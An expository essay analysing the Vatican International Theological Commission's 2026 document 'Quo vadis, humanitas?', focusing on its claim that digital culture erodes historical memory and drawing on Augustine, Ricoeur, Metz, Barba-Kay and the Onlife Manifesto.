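# Digital culture and the loss of historical memory in "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

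## The document and what it says about memory

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic document about what human beings are and how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, may change them. It was written by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic doctrine. The Holy See Press Office released the document in Italian on 4 March 2026. In the eleven of its 164 paragraphs that deal with time and memory, the Commission argues that digital culture erodes people's sense of history. It says that people lose touch with the past that formed them, the future stops meaning much to them, and they live in a present without direction.

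The Commission wrote "Quo vadis, humanitas?" chiefly in answer to two movements, transhumanism and posthumanism, and most of the document is not about memory. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Posthumanism, in the Commission's strict sense, is the view that there is no distinct human form worth preserving, and it blurs the distinction between human and machine. The Commission admits that both definitions are still somewhat fluid and that some writers treat the two as one.

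### An advisory text

Paul VI founded the Commission in April 1969, after an assembly of bishops proposed it. According to the Vatican's *International Theological Commission* page, the pope appoints its members, no more than thirty, to five-year terms, and the head of the Dicastery presides over it. The current head is Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández. The Commission lists more than thirty texts among its work. One of them, from 2000, is about memory in a different sense, namely how the Church should deal with the faults of its past.

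A Commission text is advice from scholars, and Catholics do not receive it as papal teaching. The magisterium, the Church's authority to teach, belongs to the pope and the bishops. Under the statutes that John Paul II (1982) gave the Commission in *Tredecim Anni*, its theologians study doctrinal problems of great importance, especially new ones, and offer the results to help the magisterium.

The statutes also distinguish between grades of approval. If a majority of members approve a text, the Commission may publish it, provided the Holy See has no objection. If they approve it only in general terms, it may be published as the personal work of the members concerned, and the Commission takes no responsibility for it. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* received the stronger approval. The members voted on the text itself (*in forma specifica*) and approved it unanimously at their 2025 plenary session.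 Fernández then obtained the approval of Pope Leo XIV and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. The Pope's approval cleared the text for release but did not make him the author of its claims about the internet.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) has since cited the document in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence dated 15 May. He declined to survey the literature on the subject because "authoritative contributions already exist", and included *Quo vadis, humanitas?* among the six he listed in a note. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches, so the citation gives the document some weight, but the note refers to the document as a whole and does not single out anything it says about memory.

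### How the Commission wrote it

Under the statutes, the pope or the Commission's president decides what the theologians study, though other Church bodies may propose topics. In *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco ai membri della Commissione Teologica Internazionale*, Francis (2022) told the members at the start of the Commission's tenth five-year term that he was glad they had welcomed three proposed themes. They had begun work remotely because of the pandemic. A nine-member sub-commission led by Javier Prades López worked on Christian anthropology, the theology of the human being. The full Commission discussed the subject at its plenary sessions between 2022 and 2025.

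The Commission wanted to mark the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world, by taking up its questions again. According to the Commission, *Gaudium et spes* was the first document of its rank to set out a systematic vision of the human being in the light of Christ.

The document has four chapters, each with its own key word. In the first, on development, the Commission reviews what the Council and later popes have taught about technology, then describes how recent inventions alter people's relations with nature, one another, themselves and God. The second, on vocation, covers the conditions of any human life (time, space, belonging to others) and presents life as the answer to a call. The third is about identity, which the Commission regards as a gift that each person also has to work out. In the fourth, the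 Commission describes the tensions of human existence, such as those between body and spirit or individual and community, and argues that people find fulfilment in Christ without ceasing to be human.

### The passage on memory

Paragraphs 65 to 75 are in the second chapter, most of them under the heading "Living time with a healthy sense of history". Their argument relies on two claims from the first chapter, which contains the rest of the material on technology. These are that digital technology has become an environment and that the search for correlations is pushing theory aside. In the second chapter, the Commission discusses dimensions of experience that "a certain idea of technological progress" puts at risk.

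The discussion of memory begins with historical consciousness, the awareness of living between a past that formed us and a future we expect. The Commission holds that this awareness helps form the identity of a person or a people. It also traces the idea that history moves towards a promised future to Judaism and Christianity. On this view, anyone who loses the sense of history loses part of their identity, and a Christian also loses something the faith depends on. The Commission therefore includes how computers handle data in its discussion of human nature.

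The International Theological Commission makes the central claim in paragraph 68, writing that digital culture "tends to dissolve the 'anamnestic culture' of history". In an anamnestic culture, people remember past events as still mattering in the present. The Commission refers to the German theologian Johann Baptist Metz on the loss of this sense of history. It says that "a postmodern culture of a present closed in on itself" takes the place of the anamnestic culture. This "closed present" has no living links to past or future.

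The Commission qualifies this claim with the words "tends to". A tendency can be real and still be outweighed by stronger forces, so a country with busy archives and well-attended commemorations would not refute the claim. The qualification also makes the claim harder to test, because the Commission does not say how strong the tendency is or how quickly it works. In the preceding sentence, the Commission states without qualification that "there is a loss of the sense of history" today.

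The document supports that bolder statement with interpretation and no measurements. The notes to paragraphs 68 to 71 refer to Metz, to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman on time that people consume without living it, to the historian Christopher Lasch on the mentality of survival, and to Pope Francis. These writers may well be right about modern life. But Metz's texts date from 1967 to 1997, and the web did not exist for most of those years. If the sense of history was already fading then, digital culture may have sped up the loss but cannot have started it.

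### What readers took from it

The passage got little attention in the press. *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026), from the Catholic agency OSV News, led with the danger that people who put total trust in technology will exchange the living God for a "virtual God", a phrase from the Commission's remarks on digital religion. Piro's report for the Vatican's own news service, *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*, emphasised relationship over technology. The headline of the National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission* focused on the idea that human life is a vocation. The Italian agency SIR's article *Quo vadis, humanitas?* stressed dignity, AI and identity.

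Two outlets further from the Catholic press picked up the passage, and both changed it. Gulf News' *AI could enable 'social control', warns Vatican* has a section headed "Cultural amnesia", the Commission's phrase for a society's loss of the memories that formed it. The newspaper reported as fact that digital technology "has weakened humanity's connection to the past", though the Commission had described this only as a tendency.

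The Slovak outlet Statement changed the complaint in its English-language report, *Vatican addresses humanity in the age of AI and transhumanism*. Under the heading "Memory loss in the digital age", it explained that information "appears and disappears in an endless stream". That is a familiar complaint about social media, but it is close to the opposite of the Commission's in paragraph 68, which is that data remain stored and anyone can retrieve them at any time.

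Theologians and Catholic commentators have mostly written about other parts of the document. In a blog article for the Alphonsian Academy in Rome, also titled *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, Carbajo-Núñez (2026) examined what the document offers on human development and integral ecology, the Catholic term for care of nature and the poor together. In Italy, Scandroglio (2026) discussed the risk that the human being becomes an object in *Tecnologia, social, IA*. The Spanish bioethicist José Ramón Amor Pan related the text to dignity, vocation and shared responsibility, and praised its foundations as serious. The American National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* describes the document as "a massive Catholic critique" of transhumanism and posthumanism.

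Extended commentary on paragraphs 65 to 75 is hard to find in any of these languages, or in French or German. The people best placed to criticize the argument about memory have therefore done little to criticize it, and the most useful tests of it come from historians, philosophers and psychologists who were not replying to the Commission.

### The argument in seven steps

The Commission does not number the steps of its argument, and in paragraph 68 it states the conclusion before most of the reasons. The steps below are in logical order, with the paragraphs where each appears.

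1. **The digital is an environment** (31–33). Digital technology is more than a set of tools that people pick up and put down. It is a setting they live in, with its own way of structuring what they do and how they relate to one another.
2. **Living memory gives way to stored data** (68). Communities used to carry their past in memories and in the traditions that grew out of them. Now people process and retrieve data, and a computer that stores data does not remember anything.
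3. **Correlation displaces explanation** (46, 68). Online systems collect and sort enormous amounts of data by calculating probabilities. Questions about causes, or about a meaning on which experience rests, come to look out of date.
4. **All times become contemporary** (68). When material from every period is equally at hand, the distance between periods disappears. The Commission describes this as turning time into space.
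5. **Past and future are both lost** (68–69). A present that no longer knows its past has no future either. People also lose confidence that they can understand the world and shape it, and withdraw into small, protected horizons.
6. **Other causes add to the forgetting** (70–71). The Commission names prosperity, the belief that science can solve every problem, a resignation that hopes for little, and a global economy that favours one mass-produced culture. Where memory fails, ideologues can rewrite the past or deny it.
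7. **The Christian experience of time is the remedy** (72–75). People need to recover the origin and the goal of history, and Christians hold that they can meet both in the present, through Christ. The model is Mary's song of praise in the Gospel of Luke, the Magnificat, in which she remembers what God has done and looks ahead to generations not yet born.

The document's claims about memory need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can study whether people who can look everything up remember less of their shared past, which is at least partly a question of fact. Whether a computer remembers depends on what one means by remembering, and experiments alone can't settle that. The remedy rests on belief in the Incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God became a human being at a particular moment in history. A reader may therefore agree that digital culture weakens historical memory but reject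 the remedy. A Christian may also accept the whole account of time in paragraphs 72 to 75 and doubt that the internet has done much damage to anyone's memory.

The Commission also gives causes of forgetting other than digital culture. In its first example, which comes from the Bible and involves no technology, a people grows prosperous and forgets God and the history it has lived with him. Digital culture can therefore be at most one cause among several, which is more consistent with the cautious "tends to" than with the flat statement before it.

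Only the first five steps of the argument are specifically digital, and the later ones among them depend heavily on the first. A historian who consults a database and then goes home has used a tool, which need not change their sense of past and future. Stored data can change how a whole culture experiences time only if people in some sense live among the data.

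## Digital technology as an environment and not only a tool

In paragraphs 31 to 33, the International Theological Commission argues that people live among data. It starts from the opposite view, which it considers common and understandable. Because technological innovations have brought great benefits, many people think it is enough to separate good applications from harmful ones. They assume that technology "is nothing more than a tool in our hands". A phone, for example, can be used to call an ambulance or spread slander, and on this view only the owner's choice between them calls for moral judgement.

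The Commission replies that recent advances in communication, data management, artificial intelligence, biotechnology and robotics make judgement harder. It quotes Leo XIV's July 2025 message to an AI summit, which lists the fields that AI is changing, from education to the military. The list shows that the change is large, but not that technology is more than a tool, since tools can have large effects too.

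### From motorways to social media

In paragraph 32, the Commission describes the relationship between user and tool as circular. People use the tool, and what it makes possible affects how they imagine organising their lives. Its example is the building of motorways and high-speed railways. Once people can travel fast, work spreads over a larger area, people make contacts at distances that were unthinkable before, and families arrange their lives around the longer journeys.

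The motorway example is stronger than the Commission makes it, because a motorway changes life even for people who never drive on it. If shops move to the edge of town because most customers have cars, people without cars have to travel farther to reach them. The town spreads out whether drivers are visiting a sick friend or fleeing after committing a robbery, so sorting good uses from bad ones would miss this effect.

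The Commission then turns to "intellectual technologies", among which it names digital technology, social media and AI. These are meant to enhance knowledge and so affect "what and how we think". The Commission holds that the circular effect is stronger here. People use these tools to express themselves, shape personal and collective identities, and maintain relationships. Unlike a fast train, which changes where someone can work, a social network affects how they present themselves and to whom. The Commission concludes in paragraph 33 that digital technology has become "a real living environment". The Vatican's Italian text (2026) has *ambiente di vita*, so the phrase means an environment that people live in.

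Writing, printed books and calendars also affect what and how people think, so by the logic of paragraph 32 literate societies have lived in an environment of this kind for centuries. "No longer just a tool" implies that digital technology crossed a threshold, but the Commission doesn't say what it is.

### Universal connection, and contacts without time or place

At the end of paragraph 33, the Commission says that the word "universal" now refers less to a nature that all human beings have in common and more to what they share through global connections. By the older meaning, a hermit belongs to humanity as fully as anyone else, whereas the newer meaning makes belonging depend on being in contact. The Commission does not apply this to memory, but the newer meaning would exclude the dead, who share a human nature with the living but cannot join a network.

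In paragraph 35, on relationships in this environment, the Commission first acknowledges that people have gained a wider awareness of belonging to one human family. But a person online can also feel like an insignificant dot in a flow of information that nobody governs. The Commission thinks this pushes people to form their identity within "virtual bonds (contacts) that are timeless and placeless". The data around them are always open to revision, which adds to their anxiety.

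Taken literally, "timeless" is wrong, since messaging services record the minute each message arrived. The Commission must mean that online contacts lack a setting that the people involved would remember, such as a street, a season or other people in the room. That is often true, but not always. On 27 March 2020 Pope Francis prayed in an empty St Peter's Square while people in lockdown watched on television and online. The Dicastery for Communication's *Towards Full Presence* (2023), the Vatican's pastoral reflection on social media, recalls that those who joined him were "present to one another" despite the distance. That event had a date and a place, and many of the people who remember it watched it on a screen.

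### Why the memory argument needs this step

People can set a tool aside, as a historian does with a database. If digital technology were only a tool, the Commission could criticize how people use search engines but not a change in culture.

An environment affects what people do without their choosing it. A family that keeps its photographs in a box has to take the box out to look at them, and somebody usually explains who the people in the pictures are. If the photographs are on a phone, the phone may automatically show one on an anniversary, and nobody needs to know the story behind it. The family's habits have changed because the pictures are stored somewhere else, and a community passes on its past through habits like these.

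Still, calling digital technology an environment shows only how far its influence reaches, not whether it helps or harms memory. Some environments are very good for memory. A village with a war memorial, a churchyard and streets named after local families reminds its inhabitants of the past whether or not they want to be reminded. Someone could accept everything in paragraphs 31 to 33 and expect a digital environment to do the same. To show that this environment weakens memory, the Commission needs its further claims about stored data and correlation.

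### Barba-Kay's case that digital technology is different

For its sentence on universality, the Commission cites *A Web of Our Own Making* (2023) by Antón Barba-Kay, who teaches humanities at Deep Springs College, but gives no page number. The source is probably a passage in which Barba-Kay calls digital technology "our clearest metaphor for universality as such". Tara Isabella Burton quotes it in *Clicks of Desire*, her review of the book in *The New Atlantis*.

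Barba-Kay also gives a reason, which the Commission does not, for treating digital technology as different from earlier tools. According to Merion West's *A Web of Our Own Making* (2024), his central claim is that it differs from them in kind, not in degree. In his book's introduction, *This Changes Everything (So What?)*, Barba-Kay (2023) points out that a wheel or a steam engine performs a particular physical task, while a digital device performs none and has no fixed range of uses. It also connects people and measures their responses as it does so. He considers this combination of measuring instrument and social medium its most distinctive feature.

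The first chapter of Barba-Kay's *Left to Our Own Devices* (2023) compares digital technology with writing. Literacy takes years of effort, whereas digital devices engage people's attention with almost no training. For this reason, Barba-Kay calls digital technology "natural" in an unprecedented sense. He adds that it escapes time and space and occupies the whole field of attention. If he is right, the threshold missing from paragraph 33 is the point at which a technology becomes general in its uses and effortless to attend to.

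A reviewer for *The Point*, who has taught at the same college as Barba-Kay, finds his account powerful but doubts that "natural technology" is the right name. The reviewer thinks Barba-Kay may underestimate how stubbornly human nature reasserts itself. Another review, also titled *A Web of Our Own Making*, calls his perspective "noticeably limited" because he writes as an American scholar of Western philosophy. This limitation is a problem for the Commission too, which uses the book to support a claim about what "universal" now means for everybody.

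Barba-Kay's account of online time resembles the Commission's idea of a closed present. He says, as quoted in The Point, that online time is "always only right now already, the present absolute". But he also explains why people like it. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he writes that digital technology offers an experience of time that loosens ties to place and history and so "allows us to begin again". That is a real freedom for someone with a bad reputation at home, or with a family quarrel that began before they were born. The Commission describes the loss but says little about the attraction, which makes it harder to understand why people would accept such an environment.

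### The Onlife group and its "forgetful present"

In the document's next note, the Commission dates *The Onlife Manifesto* to 2009 and attributes it to scholars working for the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communication. Both details are wrong. Floridi (2015) writes in *The Onlife Manifesto* that it was released on 8 February 2013, at a Brussels event held by DG Connect, the department for communications networks, content and technology. The project began under that department in 2012, according to *How do information and communication technologies shape our Conditio humana?* (2014), the publisher Springer's announcement of the book. In the book's opening pages, 2009 appears only in the credit for the cover image, a picture of debris in orbit, which may explain the mistake.

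Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired the group. He had coined "onlife" for an experience in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline. Floridi writes that information technologies are "environmental forces" rather than mere tools, and that they affect how people see themselves, how they socialise, how they conceive of reality and how they act on it. The Commission attaches its note to its own list of four relationships, with the environment, others, oneself and God. Both lists include the self and other people, and the Commission adds God.

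The Commission also uses "infosphere", a word associated with Floridi, without naming him. In his work, it means the whole environment of information, offline as well as online. The Commission uses it in paragraph 43 for a space with different areas, and in paragraph 46 as another name for the information revolution. Only the first use fits the argument of paragraph 33, because it describes an environment.

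The Commission doesn't mention the most relevant sentence in the manifesto, in which the group warned that an abundance of information may lead to overload, distraction and "amnesia (the forgetful present)". Paragraph 68 makes a very similar claim thirteen years later, although the group's scholars had no theological purpose. The group blamed the quantity of information, while the Commission mainly blames the way computers store and sort it. The group also wanted public life to have room for "the generosity of deliberate forgetfulness", so that people could reinvent themselves. The Commission makes no such allowance in its passage on memory.

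### What the popes had already said

The idea of a digital environment was familiar in the Church well before 2026. In his annual message for World Communications Day in 2011, Benedict XVI still wrote mainly of instruments, and asked people to put the new technologies "at the service of the integral good" of individuals and humanity (quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Papal Pencil*). Two years later, in *Social Networks*, Benedict XVI (2013) compared the networks to an agora, the public square of an ancient Greek city. He described the digital environment as part of many people's daily lives, not a parallel or purely virtual world. He also anticipated the circular relationship in paragraph 32 when he wrote that social networks come from human interaction and in turn give new forms to the communication that creates relationships.

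In paragraph 86 of *Christus vivit*, his 2019 letter to young people, Pope Francis wrote that people no longer only use instruments but live in a digitalised culture that has had "a profound impact on ideas of time and space" and on how they understand themselves. This is the closest papal precedent for the Commission's argument. The Commission quotes paragraphs 87 and 88 when it discusses young people, but does not cite paragraph 86 for its claim that digital technology is an environment.

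By 2023 it was standard for Vatican texts to describe digital technology as an environment. The Dicastery for Communication wrote of social media as "spaces" and not only "tools", adopted the word "onlife", and described people as living in an ecosystem shaped by the experience of sharing. At that October's Synod, an assembly of bishops and other delegates of the Church, Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle called the digital mission "a space, a territory". According to *A new World and a new Mission*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, most delegates found this discovery astonishing. The Synod of Bishops' *The Mission in the Digital Environment* (2026) asks the Church to embody its message within digital culture as well as use digital tools.

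Most of these texts have a missionary purpose. If people spend their time in a new place, the Church should go there and speak to them. The Commission also treats digital technology as an environment, but uses the idea to ask how that environment affects the people who live in it. Francis had asked this too, but he did not say that the digital environment makes people forget.

The Dicastery also observed that, because platforms select what to show each user, the digital environment one person sees "is never the same as that of someone else". This is a problem for shared memory, since a village memorial works partly because everyone walks past the same stone. The Commission could have used this point in its argument, but it also complicates the Commission's picture by making it harder to say that "universal" now means what everyone shares through connection.

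### Leo XIV on AI as an environment

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV rejects the view of technology as only a tool in three places, for different reasons. Paragraph 92 concerns efficiency, control and profit. Leo writes that technology is "not simply a tool", because once people judge everything by its standard, it begins to determine what matters. Paragraph 104 concerns design. Every technical tool reflects choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, so one has to ask what view of the person its makers built into it, as well as whether someone uses it for good purposes.

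Leo makes the Commission's claim only in paragraph 110, where he calls AI "an environment in which we are immersed" as well as a force to engage with. He describes the task as ecological, since AI belongs to a new dimension of our common home. He concludes that regulating AI is not enough and that people must "disarm" it, by which he means freeing it from monopoly control and the race for dominance, and opening it to debate. He also calls AI "a valuable tool" in paragraph 100. The two descriptions are consistent because a thing can be both, as a road is a tool for drivers and part of the environment for the people who live beside it.

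### Objections from two sides

Some philosophers would say that calling technology an environment confuses people with things. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", arguing that values belong to the people who make and use artefacts, not to the artefacts. On this view, the same phone can hold a grandmother's recorded stories or a thousand forgotten jokes, so a family that stops telling its stories is itself responsible.

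The motorway example answers part of Pitt's objection. The town spreads out whatever the drivers intend, so an effect can be real without being anyone's purpose. But the other part of the objection still stands, because someone planned the motorway, and someone else could have planned a railway or a different route. Calling a technology an environment can suggest that nobody is responsible for it, as with the weather. The Commission partly guards against this in paragraph 42, where it says that the media are not neutral and quotes Benedict XVI on the economic interests that profit when people regard the media as purely technical. Leo does so more fully by asking who owns and designs the systems.

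The opposite worry is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The French thinker Jacques Ellul came near to it in *The Technological Society* (1954), where he argued that technique had become autonomous. If the Commission thought the same, its appeal to recover a sense of history would be pointless, because people who cannot resist their environment could not act on the appeal.

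In paragraph 32 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, the Commission holds that people and their tools condition each other, and that tools condition their users only "to some extent". In paragraph 38 it also criticises those who present the future of AI as an almost necessary process. Both works cited in its notes take a similar position. In *Led by Our Own Lights*, Barba-Kay (2023) denies that technology has independent causal force or that its progress is inevitable, but holds that each new tool changes what people regard as possible and necessary. He thinks technology seems to act on its own because discoveries come faster than societies can settle their customs around them. The Onlife group, which included the Dutch philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek, wrote that people always exercise their freedom among possibilities and constraints, and that people and technologies shape each other.

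An environment can condition people without determining what they think or do. A person brought up in one language finds some thoughts easier to express than others but can still learn a second language. The Commission doesn't always keep to this distinction. It calls the human family's existence without social media "unthinkable" (paragraph 42) and refers to "total dependence" on systems over which the individual has no influence (paragraph 69). Total dependence would rule out the mutual conditioning described in paragraph 32. The argument about memory requires only that technology conditions people, and it would be better without these two statements.

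### How one could tell an environment from a tool

Calling digital technology an environment would mean little if any popular device counted as one. One test, suggested by the motorway, is whether people who don't use a technology still have to live by arrangements that others have made around it. The Dicastery gives some evidence that digital technology meets this test. It reports that during the pandemic, schools and workplaces moved online and some countries changed their laws to allow online sessions and voting. It also says that lack of access leaves many marginalised people "stranded on the roadside", which lacking a simple tool such as a hammer would not do.

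By the same test, digital technology is not equally an environment for everyone. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, most of them not by choice. Online banks and ministries may affect their lives, but it would be strange to say that these people form their identities through virtual contacts. The Commission's "we" therefore fits them much less well than it fits people who are online.

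In a randomised trial published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues also tested what happens when people leave part of the digital environment. The 467 participants agreed to block mobile internet on their smartphones for two weeks, though they could still make calls, send texts and use the internet on a computer. Their mental health, well-being and measured ability to sustain attention improved, and 91 per cent did better on at least one of the three. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to participants spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors.

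The result gives the Commission some support. Removing a single function from a phone rearranged people's days, including hours that had no obvious connection to the phone, as one would expect if the technology structures activity in general. The result also counts against strong determinism, because two weeks were enough to produce measurable changes. But the participants left only part of the digital world, and the people around them stayed in it. The trial also measured attention, not memory of a shared past, so it cannot show whether a family or a nation would remember more if its members spent less time online.

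Deep Springs, the college where Barba-Kay teaches, is a small example of a whole community leaving the digital environment together. Its students govern themselves, and they banned the internet during both periods when the reviewer for The Point lived there. The valley also has no mobile signal. The reviewer felt less drawn to the phone and somewhat more drawn to nature, but admitted, "Sometimes I reach into my pocket, and I do not know what for." One person's habit proves little, but it is the kind of effect the Commission has in mind, since it continued when the phone was of no use. The college has fewer than thirty students and is fifty miles from the nearest small town, which suggests how small and isolated a community may have to be to opt out together.

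## What the document means by a culture of memory

Whether a digital environment weakens memory depends on what memory is. The International Theological Commission addresses that question in paragraphs 65 to 67, before it mentions computers. Its claim that historical consciousness helps form identity applies even to small habits. A man whose grandparents lived through a famine may hate throwing food away. Knowing about the famine makes the habit part of a story that he can continue or break with, when it would otherwise be only a quirk.

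In paragraph 66, the Commission adds that historical events are signs, because they embody the meanings and values through which people express themselves. It calls this the "sacramental" structure of events. In Catholic teaching, a sacrament is a visible rite that conveys an invisible gift, so the comparison implies there is more to an event than its causes. The Commission wants people to look for the ultimate purpose of events as well as their origins. Most historians would not look for such a purpose. They can explain why the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989 and what followed, but they could not find a purpose behind it in any archive. A reader can reject this part of the Commission's view and still worry about the loss of historical memory.

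In paragraph 67, the Commission defines memory as "the recovery of the past in the present" and pairs it with a hope that looks to the future and to eternity. Together they give people a context in which life makes sense and a reason to act. Memory in this sense is not a stock of information, since a student can know the date of every battle in a war and still feel that the war has nothing to do with her. A villager who can't read takes part in an anamnestic culture, or culture of memory, by lighting a candle each year for the men who never came back.

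### Augustine and the psalm

The Commission's account of time refers to Book XI of the *Confessions*, which Augustine wrote around the year 400 as bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa. Augustine says he knows what time is as long as nobody asks him to explain it. The past no longer exists, the future does not exist yet, and the present has no length. If someone calls this year the present, most of its months are over or still to come, and the same is true of the days of the month and the hours of the day, down to an instant too short to divide. Yet people measure time, for example when they say that one speech lasted twice as long as another, and they can't be measuring something that doesn't exist.

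Augustine concludes that when people measure time, they are measuring something in their own minds. He suggests that they should speak of a present of things past, which is memory, a present of things present, which is attention, and a present of things future, which is expectation. He gives the example of reciting a psalm he knows. Before he begins, his expectation covers the whole psalm. Each verse he finishes passes into memory, so memory grows and expectation shrinks until the psalm is over. As he recites, his mind stretches into both memory and expectation. Augustine thinks time may be nothing other than this stretching, which is the "distention" of the soul that the Commission mentions in paragraph 67.

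The psalm helps explain why the Commission pairs memory with hope. Augustine can expect the next verse only because he has already learned it. Someone who had never learned the psalm, and who forgot each line as it ended, could expect more sound but no particular verse.

Augustine then says that the same is true of a whole human life, and of the whole history of humankind, of which each life is a part. This is much harder to follow, because a person can know a psalm by heart but nobody has lived through more than a tiny part of history. Augustine here turns to God, whose knowledge of all times he thinks far greater than a singer's knowledge of a song. The Commission moves from the soul to "peoples" without explaining what plays the role for a people that memory plays for the man reciting the psalm.

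Augustine also viewed distention less favorably than the Commission does. In paragraph 67, the Commission writes that the soul brings the dimensions of time together through distention. But soon after the psalm, Augustine laments that his own life is a distention, pulled apart among times whose order he does not understand. He hopes that God will gather him together again, borrowing his words from Philippians, where Paul forgets what lies behind and reaches for what lies ahead. In *Forgetting the Unforgettable?*, Stoellger sets that verse beside Psalm 137, whose singer curses his own hand and tongue should he ever forget Jerusalem. Both passages are in the Christian Bible, so a Christian culture of memory has to leave room for some forgetting.

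### Ricoeur on telling time as a story

In the same note, the Commission cites *Time and Narrative* (1983–85), a three-volume work by the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, which helps explain how a people can remember. Ricoeur combines Augustine's description of a mind that time pulls apart with Aristotle's account, in the *Poetics*, of how a plot turns separate incidents into a single action with a beginning, a middle and an end. He concludes that people make time human by telling it as a story. A plot joins the events of a life into a whole, as knowing the psalm joins its verses.

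Ricoeur describes how this works in three stages. Before anyone tells a story, people already understand others' actions in terms of goals, motives and obstacles. A storyteller or historian then arranges what happened into a plot. Finally, listeners take the story back into their own lives and see their situation differently. For example, a family may have always spoken of an uncle as cold and lazy. If the family learns that he spent three years in a prison camp, they can retell his life story differently and may start to treat his children in a new way.

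In the third volume, Ricoeur applies this to communities. He argues that people connect the time they experience with the time of clocks and planets through calendars, the succession of generations, and documents and other traces of the past. He also holds that a community's identity, like a person's, depends on the stories it tells about itself. His example is biblical Israel, which became the people it was partly by receiving and retelling its own texts.

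This supports the Commission's link between memory and identity. But Ricoeur counts archives among the things that connect people to the past, so he gives less support to the contrast in paragraph 68 between living memories and retrievable data. Some philosophers also doubt that everyone sees their life as a story. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson said that he did not, and denied that people need to in order to live well. A people might likewise know its past well without having a single story about it, and that may even be the more honest way to remember in a country where former colonisers and colonised live side by side.

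### Metz and the dangerous memory of suffering

The term "anamnestic culture" comes from the work of Johann Baptist Metz (1928–2019), who had a more demanding idea of memory than Augustine or Ricoeur. Tück (2020), in *Dem Leiden der Menschen ein Gedächtnis geben*, traces it to an experience at the end of the Second World War. The German army had drafted Metz at sixteen. One evening his company commander sent him with a message to battalion headquarters, and he wandered through ruined villages in the dark. When he returned in the early morning, everyone in his company was dead, killed in an attack by Allied aircraft and tanks.

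Metz was a student of Karl Rahner, one of the most influential Catholic theologians of the twentieth century. In *Facing the World*, a 2007 talk published in English as a journal article, Metz (2014) explained where he disagreed with his teacher. Rahner began from the conditions that make human consciousness possible, whereas Metz wanted theology to begin from people in a particular society and history. He called this approach political theology. According to Tück, Metz gave priority to the future in the 1960s and turned to memory only after engaging with the Frankfurt School, a group of critical social theorists, and with Walter Benjamin's theses on history. Benjamin taught him to ask about the people whom progress left behind.

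In *Faith in History and Society* (1977), Metz distinguished between comfortable and dangerous memories. In a comfortable memory, the past is a refuge, the "good old days". A dangerous memory disrupts the present by making people question arrangements they had accepted. A town can celebrate its medieval market without changing anything, but if its people also remember the Jewish neighbours the town drove out in 1938, they have to ask who lives in those houses now.

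For Metz, the most important dangerous memory is *memoria passionis*, the memory of suffering. Theologians had used the phrase for the suffering of Christ, but Metz extended it to everything Christians say about God, and to the suffering of strangers and even of former enemies. He thought that peace in the Middle East, for example, would require each people to remember the other's suffering as well as its own. In his view, people who suffer unjustly have an authority that everyone must respect, and it does not depend on anyone's feelings or agreement.

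Auschwitz was the test of this theology. Metz wondered why theologians could write about God after the murder of Europe's Jews almost as they had before it. Tück describes a public discussion in 1967 in which the Czech philosopher Milan Machovec asked Metz how anyone could still pray after Auschwitz. Metz answered that people could pray because people had prayed in Auschwitz. This answer makes the faith of later Christians depend on the victims, most of them Jews, so that a Christian who forgets them loses the right to speak of God. It doesn't explain why God allowed the murders. The writer Elie Wiesel, a survivor of the camp, held that there could be no theology "after" or "about" Auschwitz. In *Theology of Prayer after Auschwitz*, Duggan argues that Metz's work nevertheless offers a rich response to Wiesel.

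Jürgen Manemann, a theologian of Metz's school, shows how a church with plenty of records and commemorations can still forget. In 1962, the German bishops published a declaration that expressed pity but did not mention the annihilation of the Jews. Manemann (2002) points out in *Towards an Anamnestic Culture* that they quoted a psalm about God's forgiveness instead. He asks whether a church that had stood with the perpetrators and bystanders could speak of forgiveness before hearing from the victims. He wants the Church to be an anamnestic culture, by which he means one that keeps track of forgotten victims.

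Metz also made this kind of memory part of his idea of reason, distinguishing anamnestic reason from technical reason. Someone who reasons technically asks what works, and a thing's history doesn't matter to the answer. Metz argued that remembering the suffering of others is part of reason itself and keeps reason human. People in a culture that gave up this memory could still be clever and efficient, but they might be able to stay happy only by forgetting those whose suffering made their happiness possible. He called this condition "cultural amnesia". Kratochvíl (2008), in *Memoria passionis*, finds shortcomings in Metz's account of memory but explains its critical purpose. Metz used it to criticise the Enlightenment's picture of a person without a past, who sees the world as a place to dominate nature and other people.

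### What the Commission took from Metz

In its note to paragraph 68 on the loss of the sense of history and memory, the Commission cites a book by Metz without giving a page number. In paragraph 70, it writes that people are becoming less their own memory and more "their own unlimited experiment". Its only source for this sentence is *Lumen fidei*, Pope Francis's 2013 encyclical. The cited paragraph refers to a "massive amnesia" in the contemporary world but doesn't describe people as their own experiment.

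The sentence is almost certainly Metz's. In a lecture of October 1998, published in Spanish in *La provocación del discurso sobre Dios*, Metz described a "new man" who is less and less his memory and more and more only his own *experiencia*. The Spanish word means "experience", while the Commission uses "experiment". The difference may be the translator's choice, because Metz used "experiment" when he made the same contrast in 2007. He said then that the human being is "more than its own experiment" and is fundamentally "its own memory". Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, also spoke at the 1998 event. He was president of the Commission at the time because he headed the Vatican's doctrinal department.

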